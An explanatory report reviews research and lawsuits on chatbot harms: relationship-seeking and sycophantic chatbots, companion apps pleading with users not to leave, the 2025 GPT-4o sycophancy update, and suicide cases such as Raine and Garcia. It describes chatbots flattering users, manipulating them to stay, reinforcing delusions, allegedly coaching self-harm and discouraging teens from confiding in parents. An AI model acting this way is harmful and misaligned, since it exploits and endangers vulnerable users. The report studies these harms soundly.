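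Participants liked the relationship-seeking chatbots less as the weeks passed. They found these chatbots 11 points more engaging than colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period. Of all participants, 23% came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern.

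That falls short of compulsive use. The researchers set the length and frequency of the chats, so participants had little opportunity to lose control of them. Attachment also did not harm their health on average. The margin of error for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with a second trial, in which 1,506 people had only one conversation, suggests that political conversations helped a little and emotional ones made no difference. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

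The chatbot's memory had little effect on participants' attachment or health, although they clearly noticed it. The effect could be different when someone has confided in a chatbot for a year.

Trials like this can't rule out rare, serious harms. If nobody in a trial of 2,000 people had a breakdown, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Among hundreds of millions of users, that could be more than a million people. Severe outcomes are even less likely to appear in trials because researchers watch participants closely and stop if someone seems unwell.

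### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. Participants earned the equivalent of $40 a week for going without.

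The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by about 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general wellbeing did not clearly improve.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than for company. Work and similar tasks were the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Some said that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. An assistant could replace those conversations just by being useful, even if it never flattered anyone or claimed to have feelings. The trial is therefore evidence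 that ordinary AI use can make people slightly lonelier, but it doesn't show that any design feature is responsible.

The result needs replicating because participants knew which group they were in, and people who had just given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%, compared with 14%), although a check that adjusted for this gave similar results. The benefit was greater for people with older accounts, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. That is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that every extra hour with a chatbot does more damage.

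An earlier trial found no such effect from a companion chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day. After 21 days, the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

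The Replika result is evidence that companion chatbots aren't addictive for everyone who tries them. But a study of 183 people is too small to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found. Word games also take up time, so if chatbots do harm mainly by replacing time with friends, both groups might have been affected equally.

### Flattery

Of chatbots' design features, sycophancy has the clearest effects on how people treat one another. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it was in 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On questions about personal matters, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether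 they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community had decided that the writer was.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds of messages, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot had disapproved. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

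In the other two experiments, participants imagined a conflict and read a reply. A warm tone had no clear effect on their judgement compared with a neutral one, and the reply influenced them just as much whether they thought a human or AI had written it. Telling people that a chatbot is not human may therefore do little to protect them from its flattery.

Participants said they were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot with similar questions, but they said this after a single session. Despite its title, the paper does not show that flattery causes dependence in the sense of lost control or neglected relationships. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of flattery, because the other chatbot disapproved of the user and its criticism could have made people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because participants often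 read neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral version and ran a longer trial. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

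By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they did not spend less time with other people. The sycophantic chatbot seems to have made friends and family less satisfying by comparison, since users felt it understood them almost as well.

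The difference of 0.19 points is small, and satisfaction was not one of the trial's main outcomes. Those included whether people felt understood by others and whether they could admit they might be wrong. Flattery had no clear effect on either, or on people's emotional wellbeing. Three weeks of flattery therefore changed where people wanted to turn for advice more than it changed how they felt. It is unknown whether this change grows into isolation over several years.

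### Appeals at the end of a chat

Some companion chatbots try to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model pose as a user and end the conversation after the chatbot's fourth reply, for example by announcing that it was time to log off. They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories.

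In some replies, the chatbot hinted at a reward for staying or implied that it would be hurt if the user left. In others, it pressed the user to answer a question or ignored the goodbye. These replies came after only a few messages, so they did not depend on a long relationship with the user.

Counting farewell appeals measures only how often users see them. To find their effects, a company could randomly assign users to chatbot versions with and without the appeals, then compare how long each group stayed and how they felt the next day. Longer chats in the group that saw appeals would show that the appeals worked, but wouldn't establish compulsive use, because someone might stay five extra minutes out of politeness. To test for compulsive use, the company would also need to follow both groups for months and ask whether they had tried to cut down, lost sleep or neglected other people.

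### The April 2025 update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, unusually sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. The change was sudden and users did not choose it, so it can act as a natural experiment. If the update caused breakdowns, more of them should have begun during those days or soon afterwards.

The public evidence only loosely fits the idea that a brief update to GPT-4o caused these harms. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* gives a starting date for 86 of its 185 accounts of harm, and most of the dates fall between April and September 2025. An update that lasted a few days could have started some of these episodes, but it is unlikely to explain one that began in August. GPT-4o itself remained available after OpenAI withdrew the update, and even the ordinary version often reinforced delusions in later tests.

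OpenAI also extended ChatGPT's memory across separate chats in April 2025, and the number of users was growing quickly. Any of these changes could have increased the number of breakdowns. The pattern may also partly reflect how the accounts were gathered. The support group began collecting them in August 2025, and people with recent crises may have been more likely to find it and to remember the date. Episodes that began shortly before collection ended in February 2026 may not have been reported by then.

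Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations also became more common during 2025 on Claude, which the GPT-4o update did not affect. This rough comparison suggests a broader trend, although the update may still have added to the harm on ChatGPT.

OpenAI could test this much better with its own records. If some users received the update before others, it could compare how the two groups changed:

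effect of the update = change among users who had it − change among users who did not yet have it

If signs of delusion rose from 10 to 14 in every 100,000 users who had the update, and from 10 to 11 in every 100,000 still waiting for it, the update would account for 3 of the 4 extra cases. The fourth would be expected without the update. The withdrawal would provide a second test, since the difference between the groups should shrink once everyone had the old version back. It might not disappear, because someone who has become delusional may not recover when the chatbot changes.

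### How far design explains each harm

The evidence about design is strongest for what chatbots write, because researchers can send the same message to several models and compare the replies. It is weaker for what happens to users over months, because many other things in their lives also affect them.

| Harm | Best evidence about design | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | Models differ greatly in how they answer the same messages | Design strongly affects exposure, but how many injuries result is unknown |
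| Unwanted sexual content | Complaints about Replika rose after it added erotic selfies and fell after it restricted sexual features | Design probably has a large effect on exposure |
| Emotional reliance | The British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots | Design increases attachment within weeks, but no trial shows that it leads people to neglect relationships or obligations |
| Loneliness | The trial of two weeks without AI | Ordinary use probably adds a little, but no particular feature is known to be responsible |
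| Compulsive use | Small differences in questionnaire scores between voice and text | Very little, because the trials involved short, scheduled chats |
| Delusions | Chat logs, and the timing of reported cases | Sycophancy plausibly makes some delusions worse, but this is unproven |

These judgements apply to average users and are based on current evidence. A feature that has no measurable effect on most people could still be dangerous for someone who is manic and has not slept for three nights.

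### Deliberate choices and side effects

Companies deliberately chose some of the features that keep people talking, such as Grok's rewards for keeping up a streak and the blurred pictures that Replika used to sell subscriptions. Meta's exemption for romantic role-play was also deliberate, according to people familiar with the decision.

Sycophancy is different, because training on people's ratings of brief exchanges can produce it unintentionally. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A model trained on such choices would learn to agree more.

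The April 2025 update seems to have worked this way. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check. But Anthropic's test of one of its preference models suggests that training on approval doesn't always favour misleading replies.

It is harder to tell why companion chatbots plead with users to stay. A company may have instructed its characters to cling to people, or a model trained on novels and films may be writing what a lonely character would say. The company's hidden instructions to its characters would help settle this, as would records of which versions it tested and what it measured. The original intent matters less if the company learns from its tests that the pleading keeps people in the app, because leaving it in is then a deliberate choice.

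Companies could reduce the problem by training their models on ratings from a user's twentieth conversation, for example, rather than the first. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people gradually found the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging and the colder ones more engaging, so later ratings would give companies less reason to make their models seek a relationship. Companies would still have some reason to do so, because the relationship-seeking chatbots remained four points ahead after a month.

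## Can a single death or breakdown be traced to a chatbot?

Full chat logs and medical records can sometimes show that a chatbot probably contributed to a person's death or breakdown, but they can't show what would have happened without it. No court appears to have decided the question so far. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reviewed court dockets and the websites of attorneys general up to October 25, 2026, and found no ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

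### Why one case is hard to judge

About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and about half of American adults use chatbots. Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, thousands of the people who died would have used one, and some would have told it about their distress. Chatbot use shortly before a death is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to it, and the messages the chatbot sent the person are much better evidence.

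In an American civil case, the person suing usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not helped to cause the harm. If researchers knew how much a chatbot feature raised the rate of a harm, they could estimate the chance that it caused any one case:

chance that the feature caused a case = (rate with the feature − rate without it) / rate with the feature

The chance exceeds 50% only if the feature more than doubles the rate. For example, a rise from 10 to 25 cases per 100,000 users would give a 60% chance. No study has measured these rates for chatbots and suicide, so a court has to rely mainly on evidence about the individual.

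Many of the people in these cases were already ill. In July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged manic thinking and behaviour that led to a suicide attempt (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). Bipolar disorder causes manic episodes in people who have never used a chatbot. Another spring episode in a patient who had become manic every spring for ten years would need no special explanation. The chatbot would be a more plausible cause if he had been well for those ten years and fell ill after three weeks of nightly conversations with it.

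American courts generally hold a defendant responsible for wrongly injuring an unusually fragile person, even if a healthier person would not have been harmed. A chatbot company can therefore be liable even if the user was already ill, though it can still argue that the illness would have taken the same course without the chatbot.

Relatives and doctors may also misjudge the cause because they know only some of the facts. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleges that his therapist, who didn't know he used the app, blamed social media for his problems (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). The therapist's opinion is weak evidence that Character.AI was harmless, because the therapist had no chance to consider it, though social media could also have contributed.

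Chat logs can be incomplete because a user may have deleted conversations, borrowed a friend's phone or talked to several chatbots. Each side in a lawsuit also has a reason to quote only the passages that help it. A family might show the worst reply in a conversation of 300 messages, while the company might show the crisis line number that the chatbot gave just before it.

Even a complete log cannot show what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. Researchers can give the same messages to a safer model and compare its replies, as Moore and colleagues did in *DelusionEval*. If the safer model urges the user to call a relative, the original chatbot could have done so too, but nobody can know whether the user would have called.

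### What evidence helps

The most useful log covers the whole period of use and includes technical records that only the company has, such as the model version, the details stored in the model's memory, the company's hidden instructions and any warnings from its classifiers. Without these records, an expert can't tell whether a dangerous reply came from a temporary fault, a deliberate setting or something the user typed weeks earlier.

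If a person's sleep, schoolwork and friendships were stable until heavy chatbot use began, an older illness is less likely to explain a later breakdown or death. Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot is harder to interpret, because people often start treatment at the same time. The Danish man who became manic while writing his thesis recovered after he went to hospital, where he got other help as well as a break from ChatGPT.

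A single decision is easier to trace to a chatbot than an illness or a death. The British patient who refused antipsychotic medication did so partly because ChatGPT had advised against it. His doctors had both the advice and his explanation for following it. A death usually has many possible causes, and the person can no longer explain what they were thinking.

Warnings that a company's system detected mostly help to show what the company could have known. To show that the company's failure to act on a warning contributed to a death, the family would need evidence that some response, such as ending the conversation or alerting a parent, would probably have changed the outcome. A response is more likely to have done so if the warning came weeks before the death rather than minutes.

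### What the Raine family and OpenAI say

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that the company put engagement ahead of safety when it designed ChatGPT, and that the chatbot cultivated a relationship with Adam while drawing him away from people who could have supported him. They also allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help him write a note.

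According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in their son Adam's messages, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. They say his death was the predictable result of design choices rather than a glitch.

In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company argued that Adam's full chat history showed he had told ChatGPT about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he used it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

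OpenAI also argued, in a part of the filing quoted by Futurism, that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse of the product. The company says he broke its rules, which required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards (Gizmodo lists the alleged violations). Courts often ask whether a manufacturer could have foreseen a misuse. A company with hundreds of millions of users could expect some teenagers to ignore the rules, and someone in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to be thinking about terms of use. Still, OpenAI would have a better defence if a user repeatedly defeated strong safeguards than if he got past them with a simple excuse.

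The counts on both sides are hard to interpret without the log. Some of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide must have come from replies urging Adam to get help. If 100 such replies each used the word three times, they would account for 300 of the mentions. OpenAI's count of 100 referrals is also hard to interpret, because a chatbot can give a crisis number and then write something dangerous in the next sentence. If each referral answered a different flagged message, about half of the 200 flagged messages got no referral, though the two sides may have counted different things.

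The 200 flags are unlikely to be random false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary messages, it would take about 200,000 of them to produce 200 false flags. A classifier can make the same mistake repeatedly with one user, such as a novelist whose main character is suicidal, but nobody disputes that Adam was at risk, and OpenAI's argument about his history supports the flags.

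If Adam had been suicidal for years, he would more likely have been in danger even without ChatGPT. But if he told ChatGPT about this, the conversation contained clear reasons for it to be especially careful.

The table lists the facts that would do most to decide between the two accounts.

| Question | Finding that would help the family | Finding that would help OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the danger before he used ChatGPT? | His suicidal thoughts were rare or fading | They were already frequent and severe |
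| When did the referrals to help appear? | They became rarer, or harmful replies undercut them, as the danger grew | They continued until the end, and the other replies supported them |
| How did he get past the safeguards? | They failed after simple excuses | He defeated them only through long and skilful deception |
| Did ChatGPT affect whether he confided in anyone? | He dropped a plan to tell someone after it discouraged him | Other people already knew about the danger |
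| What could OpenAI have done about the flags? | An earlier warning would have allowed someone to step in | No realistic response would have come in time |

Investigators could answer most of these questions from his full chat history, and much of the rest from medical records and interviews. OpenAI says the original complaint used selected parts of his chats that needed more context. The company also says it has given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's account.

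A jury could also find that a long-standing illness and ChatGPT's replies both contributed to the death.

### What the judge decided in Garcia

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims to proceed against Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway did not decide whether Character.AI had caused Sewell's death.

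Garcia alleges that her son began using the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew to his bedroom, left a school basketball team and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. His therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents took his phone away in February 2024, and he found it five days later. He died shortly after exchanging affectionate messages with the character.

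The timing supports Garcia's account, since the decline she describes began after her son started using the app. But Character.AI could have pointed to other possible causes, including the disorders his therapist diagnosed and the conflict at home over his phone. Garcia could have answered that the app had contributed to both. At a trial, each side could have tested these explanations with witnesses and records.

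Conway's most important decision was to treat the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, rather than the ideas expressed in it, and to allow those claims. Under Florida law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Courts generally don't apply this rule to ideas or words, so a publisher isn't liable for a novel in the way that a carmaker is liable for faulty brakes. Garcia's complaints about the app included its lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems, and characters that behaved like humans.

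This distinction affects what a family has to prove. For each alleged defect, a jury would have to consider what a better design would have changed. The app was rated for ages 12 and over at the time, so an age check alone might not have kept Sewell out. It would have helped only if the company had then refused to serve him or given him a safer version. Garcia's argument about missing warnings depends more on what she would have done, and she alleges that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known its dangers.

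The defendants also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred all the claims. Conway accepted that Character.AI's developer could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. A later court could decide that it is after hearing more evidence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a 2026 article in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have not yet decided whether existing law covers cases in which chatbots contribute to self-harm or violence.

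### A settlement without an answer

Garcia and the defendants announced in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The court closed the case but gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, CNN reported in an article carried by KEYT. The terms were not available.

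Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company planned to keep operating while it looked for a buyer, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to use its intellectual property.

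Character.AI's bankruptcy is poor evidence about whether its chatbots had harmed anyone, because the company had other difficulties besides the lawsuits. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also reports serious problems with revenue. The company had lost its founders to Google two years earlier and had ended open-ended chat for minors.

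Garcia formally dropped her case on October 15, three days after the bankruptcy filing. She did so "with prejudice", which means she can't bring the same claims again. Moen found that the settlement's terms do not appear in the court record.

A settlement doesn't show which side was right, because a company may pay even if it expects to win. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10% chance of losing a case and paying $50 million, and that a trial would cost it $4 million in legal fees whether it wins or loses. Its expected cost is $9 million (10% × $50 million + $4 million), so it would expect to save money by settling for anything less. It would also avoid handing over internal documents and having its employees testify in public. A family with a strong case might accept the offer to avoid years of litigation and the risk of losing.

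Settlements can compensate families and encourage companies to change their products, but they end a case before a court has tested the evidence. In Garcia's case, no jury decided whether her son would have lived if the app had been different, and no higher court considered Conway's views on products and speech. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, predicted a long period of further litigation.

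### The other cases against OpenAI and Google

By May 2026, people had filed more than two dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and other chatbot makers over suicides, breakdowns, stalking and mass shootings, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). In one, the Scott family alleged wrongful death and the unauthorised practice of medicine, and asked a California court to pause ChatGPT Health. A court might be able to judge from ChatGPT's replies alone whether it had practised medicine, but the wrongful-death claim would still require proof that those replies contributed to the death.

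A court has combined some of the mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a coordinated proceeding in California. OpenAI announced this in February 2026 and said the families' lawyers planned to file more cases. It asked people to reserve judgement because early court filings often leave out important circumstances. That caution applies to OpenAI's answers as well as the families' complaints.

Coordination can spare families from separately investigating the same questions, such as how OpenAI tested GPT-4o and what its staff knew about long conversations. Evidence from one company database might help dozens of families, but it can't establish what happened to each person. One user may have been well before using ChatGPT, while another had already been in hospital three times. A design flaw that contributed to one user's breakdown might have played no part in the other's.

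Google also faces claims over its own chatbot. In a case that reached federal court in California in November 2026, a North Carolina couple allege that Gemini on a school-issued laptop drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). They say she was previously healthy. If her medical and school records support that, an earlier illness would be a less likely explanation, although many adolescents hide distress from their parents. The school may also have logs and device settings that could help show what happened.

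### Why states may not need to prove who was harmed

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The suit names Sam Altman as a defendant alongside the company and alleges deceptive practices and harm to people in Florida. Uthmeier has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

More states sued OpenAI on October 14. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, put the number suing at eight or more. It listed separate suits that day by Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and quoted Iowa's attorney general. Oregon sued in November.

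The October suits include allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, friends or the authorities. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how well it tests ChatGPT for safety. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model.

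The states are suing under consumer protection laws. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. These laws vary, but a state seeking such remedies often has to prove only that a company's practice was deceptive or unfair, not that it injured a particular person. If a company advertised that its chatbot always gave suicidal users a crisis number, but the company's own tests showed that it did so only half the time, a state could argue that the advertisement was deceptive even if nobody had died.

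A private person usually has to prove more than a state does. In her consumer claim, Garcia had to allege a deceptive act, causation and actual damages. She alleged that Character.AI offered characters described as licensed therapists, and that her son had used one. Conway noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that her son believed the character was licensed, but the claim went ahead because she also alleged that he believed the characters were real. A state might be able to challenge the "licensed" label without showing what any one child believed.

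The evidence in a state case can therefore differ from that in a family's case. Audits can show how a chatbot responds to thousands of messages, though not why a particular person died. A state could compare those results, and the company's internal tests, with what the company told the public. The state might still need evidence of general causation if it argued that a practice was unfair because it was likely to injure people. If it sought compensation for individual users, it might also have to establish who was harmed and by how much.

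The age of the evidence could also matter. The Associated Press noted that the allegations in the October suits might all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. A court can penalise a company for past conduct, but before ordering new safeguards it would probably want to know whether the current product still has the same faults. The states argue that it is far from clear that the new version is safer.

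State cases can also end in settlements. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI could make a similar agreement without any court deciding whether ChatGPT had caused a death.
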